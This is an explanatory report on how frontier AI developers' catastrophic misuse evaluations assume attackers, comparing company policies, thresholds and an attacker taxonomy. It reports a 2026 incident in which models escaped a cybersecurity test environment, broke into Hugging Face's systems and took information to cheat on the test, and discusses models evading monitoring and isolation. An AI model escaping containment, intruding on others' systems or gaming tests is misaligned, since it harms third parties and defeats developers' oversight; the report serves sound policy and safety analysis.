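# Catastrophic misuse evaluations of frontier AI models: who the attacker is assumed to be, and whether AI favours cyber attack or defence

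## What a catastrophic misuse evaluation is and why it assumes an attacker

A catastrophic misuse evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone deliberately cause mass harm. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests before release and sometimes during training. The results help them decide whether to release a model as it is, add protections first, limit it to vetted users or keep it in-house.

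Companies mostly test under frontier safety policies they have written themselves, which set out the severe risks they will test for and how they will respond to the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve of these policies, the earliest from September 2023. Eleven list biological or chemical weapons as a concern, often within the wider class of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, ten list offensive cyber operations, and only six list automated AI research.

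OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) justifies this focus with five conditions that a danger must meet before the company tracks it closely. There must be a plausible way for the model's ability to cause harm, and the company must be able to measure that ability. The harm must be severe, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that the same actor could not already cause it, at that scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021. OpenAI judges that biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks meet all five conditions, and it prioritises biological tests over chemical ones because a biological attack could do more damage.

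Nuclear weapons are a notable omission because they are clearly catastrophic. OpenAI treats them as a subject for further research. It explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that covers its legal duties, that much of the necessary expertise is classified and that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Practical limits therefore partly determine which risks developers test for.

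### Misuse and accident

Misuse means that a person intends harm and the model helps. In an accident, the model malfunctions or acts in ways that neither its developer nor its user wanted. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same division, with a third category for systemic effects such as those on jobs. A perfectly obedient model can be dangerous through misuse because it will obey malicious users too.

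In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. No outside criminal had asked for the attack. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, treats the episode as a case of dangerous ability combined with loss of control. A misuse evaluation measures the skills these models used, but it does not test whether a model would use them without being asked. Its designers assume that a person with bad intentions would direct the model.

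### What counts as catastrophic

California has put a number on the word. Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, along with summaries of their assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws and policies, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

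- more than 50 people killed or seriously injured; or
- property damage or losses above $1 billion.

The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

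The weapons clause describes a human attacker assisted by AI, while the cyber clause describes a model acting more or less alone. A hacker who directed a model at every step would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, however large the damage. Company policies are generally written with such hackers in mind. METR describes the usual cyber concern in these policies as models that enable malicious actors to automate or enhance attacks.

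The figure of 50 was a drafting choice. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had a dollar figure of the same order but gave the number of people only as "many individuals". OpenAI's legal document instead follows California, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, and OpenAI notes there that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. The Framework's dollar threshold is more than a hundred times higher. That threshold may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging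 Face* (2026) reported.

These thresholds affect which attackers a tester considers. A small group with a known chemical agent might plausibly injure more than 50 people. Far fewer groups could kill or gravely injure thousands, so a tester who adopts the higher threshold will spend more effort on agents that spread from person to person and on people able to handle them. The phrase "single incident" also limits which attacks qualify. A thousand separate extortion attacks that each destroyed $2 million of property would destroy $2 billion in total, but if each counted as its own incident, none would come near California's threshold.

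### The basic terms

A threat actor, or attacker, is a person, group or state that might deliberately use a model to cause harm. The adversary model is the set of assumptions, stated or implied, about that actor's skill, knowledge, money, time, organisation and aims.

Uplift is how much better an actor performs with the model than with the other resources available. Marginal risk is the risk of harm that a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. People often confuse the two, but a large uplift can add little risk. If a model raises someone's chance of success from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, the uplift is tenfold, but the added risk from that person is still tiny.

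Both terms need a baseline, and the choice can decide the result. California's law builds marginal risk into its definition by excluding information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of AI model that includes chatbots). OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, so it and the California law both exclude today's chatbots from the comparison. The CSIS guide compares against whatever the actor already has, which may now include a capable model.

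Suppose a rival has already released a free model that gives the same dangerous help as a new one. The new model adds nothing to the tools attackers have now, but it adds as much as the rival's did to the tools they had in 2021. With a moving baseline, such as attackers' current tools, risk can climb release by release while each developer truthfully reports a small addition. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, can lead a developer to restrict a model when the restriction no longer denies attackers anything.

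A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or restricts release. OpenAI has two for each danger it tracks. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" needs them during development too. In September 2026, the company placed a model at Critical for cybersecurity for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without step-by-step human direction. An attacker with access to such a model and a reason to use it would need little skill.

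### Three ways to test

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three main evaluation methods. In an automated test, the model answers questions or works through multi-step tasks without human help. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. In a human uplift trial, researchers give one group of people access to the model and compare their performance with that of a group without access.

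The assumed attacker is easiest to see in the trial, because the participants stand in for the attacker. If the trial recruits biology graduates instead of people with no scientific training, or gives participants a month instead of an afternoon, they represent a different attacker. In red-teaming, the result depends on which experts take part and what resources they have.

Automated tests also assume an attacker, though less obviously, partly through the number of attempts they allow. Many such tests let the model try a task several times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the score depends on the number of attempts as well as on the model. Zhang asks whether five attempts or a hundred better reflects the time and money an attacker could sustain. A hundred might suit a hacker who can check each result at once and try again. It would overstate what someone in a laboratory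 could do if they had materials for only two attempts and had to wait weeks to learn whether the first one worked.

Developers commonly say they want their tests to be realistic. Zhang argues that whether a test is realistic depends on who the attacker is assumed to be, so a developer who hasn't specified an attacker can't check whether a test is realistic. This seems right, and it applies to reassuring results as much as to alarming ones.

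### One answer and three actors

Take a harmless case. Someone describes a laboratory procedure that keeps failing and asks a model why, and the model correctly identifies the mistake.

We can't say whether a model is dangerous without specifying who is using it, because the same answer helps some people more than others. It may help a person with no training a great deal, since they might never have found the mistake alone and might not have known what to search for. A trained scientist would probably have worked it out by the next day or asked a colleague, so the model saves them some hours. A state programme gains nothing, because its staff stopped making that mistake years ago.

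This does not make the untrained person the greatest danger, because what an actor still lacks matters as much as what the model supplies. The CSIS guide pictures each actor climbing a ladder towards the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible. The rungs are skill, money, equipment, materials and staff, and different actors start with different rungs in place. A model can supply some of the missing ones. The novice in the example has received that kind of help but may still lack a laboratory, materials and the practical skill to use them.

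Other kinds of help benefit experts more than novices. According to the guide, researchers in August 2026 used AI models trained on genetic sequences to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, of which 16 worked. The project needed expert staff, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, so a novice could do almost nothing with a model like that, while a well-equipped laboratory could do a good deal. A single scale of dangerousness that assumes novices always gain most is therefore also inadequate. Developers have so far worried mostly about novices. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

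### The second assumption: defenders

A test of attacking ability has to assume something about the defender, because the same attack can succeed against one target and fail against another. OpenAI's description of its Critical model refers to "well-protected systems", and how alarming such a model is depends on how well protected those systems are. A model that breaks into an unmonitored practice network may do much worse against a company whose staff notice the intrusion within minutes.

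Biology also has defenders, such as the firms that screen orders for synthetic DNA and the agencies that watch for outbreaks. But a model that helps someone make a pathogen does not also produce a vaccine, which people must still develop, manufacture and distribute. Attack and defence are much more closely linked in cyber, because attackers and defenders both have to find a software flaw before they can exploit or fix it. The programming skill used to write an exploit is often useful for writing a fix too. The CSIS guide cites a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches.

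A high score on a cyber test is therefore ambiguous in a way that a high score on a biological weapons test mostly is not. A high-scoring model could lead to fewer successful cyber attacks if defenders get it first and install their fixes quickly. Zhang instead emphasises that an attacker needs only one way in while defenders must cover them all, and that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust fully inside the systems most likely to be attacked. OpenAI builds this uncertainty into its policy, which states the concern that a High cyber model may upset the current balance between offence and defence.

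### What is in dispute

One of the three questions behind most arguments about these evaluations is who the assumed attacker is, and whether the people in the trials, the settings of the automated tests and the attackers on record resemble each other. A finding about novices cannot settle an argument about states, although people regularly use it that way.

Another question is whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more. If it helps defenders more, withholding a capable model may do harm, and a threshold based on attacking skill alone would mislead a developer. The case for restricting access is much stronger if attackers gain more, even for a year or two while defenders catch up.

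This scope leaves out some other harms from AI. California's law concentrates on catastrophic risk rather than on more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from its 2026 edition, on the grounds that other assessments cover them. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Its legal document still lists harmful manipulation, but OpenAI argues there that monitoring after release may suit that danger better than testing beforehand. Critics see a pattern of such choices diverting attention, money or legal protection from harms already under way to harms that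 may never happen.

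## How developers' policies define the attacker

Developers describe the attackers they worry about in their frontier safety policies, usually in a few words. For a study that began as a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, Zhang went through the policies of the twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026 and copied out every description he found of a threat actor connected with CBRN weapons or offensive cyber operations. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor for either danger. The other developers' descriptions range from a single noun to a person with a stated level of education, a budget and a deadline.

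His entries are short fragments, and some come from passages that do not define a threshold. For example, "terrorists" and "professional hackers" come from an appendix in which OpenAI discusses safeguards against malicious users. The xAI entry is only the word "terrorists", with the same page number as the OpenAI entry directly above it. This looks like a copying error, so the entry is poor evidence of what xAI's policy contains.

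The wording Zhang gives for OpenAI's thresholds matches OpenAI's documents. Anthropic has revised its policy three times since the version he read. The wording and dates for the remaining companies come from Zhang.

| Developer and date of policy | Biological and other CBRN weapons | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background, creating a known threat. Critical: an expert developing a novel threat, or a model that completes the whole process without a person | No actor in either threshold. "Unilateral actors" appear in the description of the Critical risk |
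| OpenAI's legal framework, May 2026 | The same novice and expert | Tier 2: "small organizations". Tier 3: no actor |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Known weapons: individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees. Novel weapons: for example, moderately resourced teams backed by experts (Anthropic has since revised this threshold) | No actor |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
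| Meta, April 2026 | Actors of low or moderate skill, including small cells; high-skilled actors; groups with extensive resources | No attacker. The yardstick is work that takes expert teams a month or more |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Medium-skilled actors (for example, with a science or engineering education); experts (PhD-level education in related fields) | Low-skilled and low-to-medium-skilled actors; a well-resourced expert |
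| Amazon, February 2025 | A person who is not an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled actor, such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations |
| Magic, July 2024 | A malicious non-expert or an expert | A malicious expert; also an actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing |
| G42, February 2025 | An individual with only introductory biology experience | "Even a determined actor" |

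Magic is a start-up that builds AI for programming, and G42 is a technology group based in Abu Dhabi.

### Biological thresholds describe a person

A model reaches OpenAI's High biological threshold when it gives a novice enough help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give, to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes people with no scientific training. It does not specify how much time or money the novice has, whether they have a laboratory, or whether they work alone.

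A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to the right equipment, it could complete the whole process of producing a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. This second condition does not depend on the skill of the person who set the model to work.

Anthropic's wording, as Zhang quotes it, has two similar levels, pairing people with basic technical backgrounds with known weapons and expert-backed teams with novel ones. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic mentions groups at the lower level, including "relatively small teams". For novel weapons, it also refers to the strongest plausible actors "not bound by a credible governance regime". That could include some states, which OpenAI's lower threshold does not cover because the risk OpenAI attaches to it is terrorism by non-state actors.

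Pairing novices with known weapons and experts with novel ones makes some sense, because a model has to contribute something new to change what an expert can do.

But the pairing leaves out an expert who wants to make a known weapon and would succeed sooner or more reliably with a model's help. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the document on its legal duties, puts a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in Tier 1, the lowest of three. Tier 2 requires meaningful help to novices, and Tier 3 requires novel threats or full automation. Read literally, a model could save an expert a year of work on a known agent and stay in Tier 1. OpenAI could reply that the danger is not new because the expert could already do the work. That reply is convincing for an expert with plenty of time and colleagues, but less so for one working alone, who may give up if the work takes too long.

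Google DeepMind describes its actors by their resources but not their skill. Its policy also covers attackers who might steal the model. In a passage quoted by Zhang, the company reasons that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from CBRN help are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft. It compares them with the third of five levels of attacker defined by RAND, an American research institute, which covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Because the assumed attacker affects both the company's security and its tests, the security could be too weak and the tests too narrow if the people who would gain most from the model have more resources than Google DeepMind supposes.

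Meta makes the finest distinctions, with at least five descriptions of CBRN actors, from those of low and moderate skill to a group with extensive resources. Microsoft is more specific about education, equating expertise with a PhD-level education in related fields and giving an education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) as its example of medium skill.

### Cyber thresholds often describe a task

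OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. The model might do this by automating a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. OpenAI does not specify who would supply that goal.

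OpenAI mentions people only in the accompanying risk descriptions. At the High level, it expects automation to increase the volume of existing attacks. At the Critical level, it fears a catastrophe from "unilateral actors", which could mean a lone hacker or a government acting without allies.

In Zhang's survey, Meta's cyber wording refers to things, presumably software flaws, that human expert teams would need a month or more to find and that a model could find for much less money or time. The experts serve as a measure of difficulty and may have nothing to do with the attacker. The wording applies equally well to a state that already employs such teams and would save on salaries, and to a criminal group that could never have hired them and would gain a new ability.

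The contrast with biology is only a tendency. Microsoft, Amazon and Magic all describe cyber attackers by their skill. Google DeepMind mentions well-resourced states, but the phrase is on the same page as its remarks on theft and might describe who would steal the model. Five of the twelve entries in Zhang's survey have no cyber actor, while three have no CBRN actor, or four if we disregard the doubtful xAI entry. These counts hardly differ, but the contrast is clearer in how OpenAI and Meta word their thresholds, and in Anthropic's policy, for which Zhang lists detailed biological actors and no cyber actor.

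One likely reason for the difference is that a biological attack requires a person to handle materials, at least until laboratories are far more automated. The risk therefore depends on whether the model enables that person to do the work. In a cyberattack, the model can do much of the work itself, so a tester can give it a target and see whether it gets in. The tester may never need to decide whose skill the model is replacing.

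A threshold based on a task is also easier to test, because evaluators can find out whether a model can break into a practice network without recruiting a few dozen amateur hackers.

Even when a model needs no skilled operator, the attacker's money and access still matter. Suppose a model can break into a well-defended system but needs $2 million of computing to do it. A rich state could use it often, but a small gang could not, so the danger depends on how many attackers can afford it and what they want. A threshold based only on whether a model can break in would treat this model the same as one that needs $200 of computing.

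Leaving out the attacker also makes the threshold depend more on the target, which OpenAI does not define precisely either. "Reasonably hardened" could describe a large bank or a regional hospital that installs its updates on time. A model would reach the threshold sooner if its developer tested it against defences like the hospital's.

OpenAI's wording also has to cover attacks by the model itself, so a description of what the model can do is more useful than a profile of a criminal. A model with High cyber ability that could also act on its own for long periods might get around the monitoring and isolation OpenAI uses to control it. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misaligned models, meaning models that cause harm on their own initiative, when it uses a High cyber model internally on a large scale. It has no such requirement at the High biological level.

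OpenAI nevertheless added a human attacker to part of this wording in May 2026. Tier 2 of its legal framework closely follows the High cyber threshold, with the same hardened targets and relevant vulnerabilities, but it describes "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". OpenAI does not explain the addition or define a small organisation. A ransomware group of ten would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether a lone hacker or a well-funded military unit would. The two thresholds may still lead to the same decision in practice.

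### How hard the attacker is assumed to try

A policy also needs an assumption about how much effort an attacker will put into getting the most from a model. According to METR, policies commonly include an intention not to underestimate a model's full abilities. Developers express this intention partly through elicitation, the work of drawing those abilities out.

OpenAI says its tests should approximate the full ability that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract. Its testers use the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If OpenAI plans to let people download the model, the testers should also try retraining it, because attackers will be able to. Even then, OpenAI regards the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since people keep finding better ways to use existing models.

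The biological threshold describes a novice, but the tester standing in for that novice has excellent tools and a model without its usual protections, which few novices could arrange themselves.

This mismatch is defensible because one skilled person can find a way around a model's refusals and publish it, and thousands of unskilled people can then copy it. A developer that tested only what a typical novice could do on release day would miss this risk. However, a high score may reflect what novices could do after others had helped them more than what they could do now.

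Zhang quotes similar commitments from other companies. Meta wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries whose capabilities reflect the specific deployment context", taking into account their money, computing and access to restricted materials or laboratories. Microsoft says testers should extrapolate from the resources they used to those available to actors. But these actors range from a low-skilled hacker to a well-resourced expert, and the right extrapolation for the first would be far too small for the second.

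Developers that let people download their models have the most reason to describe the attackers they consider. They can't monitor how people use a downloaded copy or withdraw it if they have misjudged the danger, and users can strip out its safety training. Yet Zhang finds that major developers of downloadable models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published no such description. Meta and OpenAI, which have also released downloadable models, do have policies.

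### What has changed since the survey

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called a living document, on 18 December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025. In the second version, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels of ability, which had played no part in its operational work. It defined a High model as one that significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical model as one that opens a qualitatively new route to such harm, with no ready precedent.

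OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, a month after Zhang's cut-off date. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applied relevant parts of it to emerging laws. The new document also has an even lower level, Tier 1.

OpenAI announced the rewrite and the other changes in August 2026 in response to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

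The planned changes mostly concern the model itself as a source of danger. OpenAI wants the new framework to combine monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment, and to better reflect the abilities of future models. The announcement contains no new description of human attackers. OpenAI has good reason to concentrate on containment, since its own model has just attacked another company, but it still needs to define the novice and the expert in its biological thresholds.

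OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026, so Version 2 seems to be the current text. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. This may or may not be the rewritten framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview published on 18 November, describes the protections at each stage from research to public release.

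In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But it placed Astra at that level on 1 September 2026, apparently without having made the update.

Version 2 requires that a Critical model find and exploit flaws "without human intervention", while OpenAI's September announcement describes a model that does so "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed occasional help from a skilled operator would fit the announcement's description but arguably not meet Version 2's requirement. The announcement is probably a plain-language summary, but the difference matters when judging who could use such a model. An attacker without a skilled operator could use a model that needed no help, but might fail with one that needed a little.

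Anthropic revises its policy more often. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic promised in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. That version took effect in September 2023, and Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Zhang read version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 2 April. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3, on 26 May, so his phrase about moderately resourced, expert-backed teams may no longer apply. The policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July. A comparison of policies can be out of date within weeks, and two articles that cite "Anthropic's threshold" may be referring to different attackers.

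### Words without definitions

A recent biology graduate who has never worked in a laboratory outside her degree would probably count as a novice under OpenAI's policy, since she has a basic relevant background. She also fits Anthropic's example of a basic technical background, an undergraduate STEM degree. Microsoft gives a STEM education as an example of medium skill, so she would rank a level higher there. Amazon would presumably not class her as an expert in the subject, and she knows more biology than the individual in G42's policy.

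A computer science graduate is harder to classify. A STEM degree matches Anthropic's example, but OpenAI requires a *relevant* background, and it is debatable whether programming is relevant to making a biological weapon, especially now that much biology involves computing. If one company recruited biologists for a trial and another recruited programmers, both could truthfully report that they had tested people with basic technical backgrounds. The biologists might do better with or without a model, but they might also gain less from it because they already knew more.

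The term "expert" has the same problem at a higher skill level. OpenAI doesn't define it. Microsoft's standard, PhD-level education in related fields, is clearer, but it doesn't specify which fields are related. It would also exclude a technician with twenty years of practical experience and no doctorate, who might be more dangerous than a PhD holder for some laboratory work.

Developers describe the attacker's resources even more vaguely. Of the companies in Zhang's survey, only Magic specifies a sum of money or a length of time. Anthropic's wording on novel weapons referred to "moderately resourced" teams. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that one of its models would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A moderately resourced team might have a few hundred thousand dollars, while a moderately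 resourced state programme might have a thousand times that, along with its own laboratories and legal protection for its staff.

Magic's definition of the attacker is much easier to test against. The company assumes an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million to spend on computing, and is concerned about a substantial chance that this attacker could break critical infrastructure. A tester could set a matching budget and deadline, and an outsider could dispute the figures, which is hard to do with a term like "well-resourced". However, "substantial chance" is undefined, and $1 million tends to buy more computing as prices fall, so the same definition describes a more powerful attacker each year.

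Zhang argues that testers can calibrate against even a partial description of a person, but not against a label such as "terrorists". He compares the situation with ratings of companies' environmental and social performance. A 2022 study by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that correlations between six major agencies' ratings ranged from only 0.38 to 0.71. About 38% of the divergence arose because the agencies chose different attributes to assess. The comparison is suggestive, but developers disclose far too little for anyone to calculate a similar figure for AI evaluations.

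OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than its rival. But "High" and "Critical" are OpenAI's own levels, and a rival that tested its model with a different attacker in mind may have published nothing that shows whether the model reaches them. Anthropic's rules also take other developers into account, in an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

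Suppose company A reports that its model gives no meaningful help to a "low-skilled actor", and company B reports that its model does help a "novice". The results may differ because B's novices had more training and were better able to act on the model's advice. Until both companies say whom they tested and what resources those people had, readers can't tell which model is more dangerous.

### Why developers leave the attacker vague

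Developers rarely give specific reasons for describing attackers vaguely. OpenAI gives general reasons for keeping its policy flexible and some of its results private, and these would also apply to descriptions of attackers.

One reason to avoid a detailed attacker profile is that models, and the methods for using them, change quickly. OpenAI says that it is constantly refining its practices, and Anthropic wants risk governance to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". A detailed profile written in 2024 could be obsolete by 2026, as Magic's computing budget may already be, so the policy would need frequent revision.

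Another is that OpenAI does not want a single score to decide the matter. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgement on all the evidence. The committee can therefore act when a model falls just short of a threshold but other evidence is worrying. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The same discretion could let a company under commercial pressure decide that a borderline model falls below the threshold, and a loosely described attacker would make that decision harder to challenge.

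Developers also risk publishing information that would help attackers, known as an information hazard. OpenAI says it may redact or summarise what it discloses about test results and safeguards to protect safety or its intellectual property. Real attackers could learn what to work on from a precise account of where a would-be attacker fails and which missing skill a model supplies. Zhang accepts that secrecy may reduce this risk, but objects that it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the quality of a test or compare its findings with those of other tests.

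The information-hazard argument seems strong for details such as the exact step at which participants failed, which could help an attacker. It seems much weaker for a description of the assumed attacker. Saying that this person has a biology degree, six months, $50,000 and two helpers reveals almost nothing, since attackers already know what they have. Developers could publish that description and still withhold details that would help an attacker. Magic's policy, for example, gives an education, a time limit and a budget without describing any method of attack.

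OpenAI may have a fuller profile of the attacker than it publishes. It says that it maintains a threat model for each danger it tracks, which the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves, and the adversary mentioned in its elicitation rules comes from that threat model. Outsiders cannot tell whether a careful internal profile exists or whether the testers used it.

An early commentary on version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the clearer account of how tests and protections fit together. It expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cyber, and objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI must be that they work, which makes the document less of a commitment. Leaving the attacker undefined adds to that problem, because whether protections are sufficient depends on whom they have to stop. For example, a filter that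 stops a frustrated student may not delay a patient, well-funded team for long.

Zhang cites earlier reviews of the industry's risk management, which found that companies lacked explicit numerical limits on acceptable risk and identified risks incompletely. Identifying a risk under ISO 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, includes understanding its sources and the scenarios through which harm would occur, so for deliberate misuse it includes understanding the attacker, who is the source of the risk.

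OpenAI has since described a somewhat more quantitative approach. According to its legal framework, it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and its cyber tiers are measurable thresholds that incorporate risk estimates. However, the published tiers contain no probabilities and no figures for how many people fit each description, and an estimate of the probability of harm would need both. For example, a model that helps one novice in a thousand poses more risk if ten thousand novices want to cause mass harm than if ten do.

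## Taxonomies and risk models that specify the attacker

Researchers have tried to replace labels such as "expert" and "well-resourced" with descriptions that testers can use. Some have built taxonomies, which describe an attacker's skill, money and other attributes. Others have built risk models, which also estimate how many such attackers exist, how often they attempt attacks and how much damage they do.

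### Six attributes of an attacker

Zhang proposes that developers describe every attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. He gives two example profiles, and the table uses the one for cyber attacks, which describes a small criminal group that wants money.

| Attribute | Lowest and highest tiers | The criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication: what the actor can do with an AI model | From typing prompts into an existing service to breakthroughs that redefine what is possible | Tier 3 of 5: builds tools and automated workflows around models |
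| Prior domain knowledge: what the actor already knows about the harmful field | From nothing relevant to intuitive mastery | Tier 2 of 5: knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organisational capacity | From a lone actor or tiny cluster to an institution of 100 or more | Tier 2 of 5: five people with an informal leader |
| Operational infrastructure: equipment and systems the actor already has | From publicly available resources to large permanent facilities | Tier 3 of 4: its own purpose-built systems |
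| Financial capacity: what the actor could still buy | From under $1,000 to over $10 million | Tier 3 of 5: $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time horizon, including preparation | From under a day to more than six months | Tier 2 of 5: a day to a week |

Technical sophistication refers only to skill with AI. A veteran hacker whose only experience with AI is using a chatbot would score low on it and high on domain knowledge.

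The criminal group has money and can work with models, but it knows little about its targets. Zhang concludes that a model would help it most by filling gaps in its knowledge. He would therefore test, over several continuous sessions, whether the model speeds up research on a target and lets people with less expertise carry out particular attacks. A tester could go further by recruiting five people with limited hacking knowledge and giving them a week and a budget. The size of the budget would still be debatable, because the top of the group's financial tier is twenty times the bottom.

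Zhang's other profile is a microbiologist with graduate training who works alone, has access to a university laboratory, has less than $1,000, and has been planning for months. This person already has the knowledge, so Zhang would test whether a model helps with planning, and would recruit participants with expertise. A developer who described both attackers as "moderately capable" might use the same test for both.

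Zhang's description of the criminal group doesn't quite match the tiers he gives it. He calls the group's fluency with AI "intermediate", but that is his term for tier 2. He also says the group rents its infrastructure, but tier 3 infrastructure belongs to actors who own and control it. The microbiologist has hardly used AI beyond consumer chatbots, yet appears in a tier for people who run their own models. These may be slips, but they suggest that two assessors could easily place the same attacker in different tiers. Zhang checked his taxonomy against published criteria for taxonomies, but that check does not measure whether independent assessors agree.

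Some tiers also rest on better evidence than others. Zhang's tiers for money draw on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. He estimates that the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. His tiers for time in cyber use figures from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone noticed them, a median of 14 days in 2025. Those figures leave out preparation, which his definition includes, so they probably understate how long hackers work on an attack. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats the figures as a rough guide.

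He wants developers to commit to an attacker profile before they run a test, and an independent body to keep a public register of profiles and results, as economists register trials in advance. This would prevent a developer from seeing a reassuring result and then deciding which attacker it applied to.

The six attributes leave out what the attacker wants. A group seeking a ransom and a group seeking to wreck a hospital's records could have identical profiles. Only the first needs a victim who can pay and a way to restore the files afterwards, so the same model might help the two groups to different degrees.

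### RAND's levels and Irregular's matrix

One of Zhang's sources was a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. RAND ranks attacks by operational capacity (OC):

- OC1: amateur attempts.
- OC2: professional but opportunistic efforts, such as one person proficient in information security with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment.
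- OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions.
- OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that the OC levels describe operations, then adapts them to actors. The distinction between operations and actors matters most for states. An intelligence agency might run dozens of OC4 operations and one OC5 operation in a year, and a single label for the agency would hide the difference.

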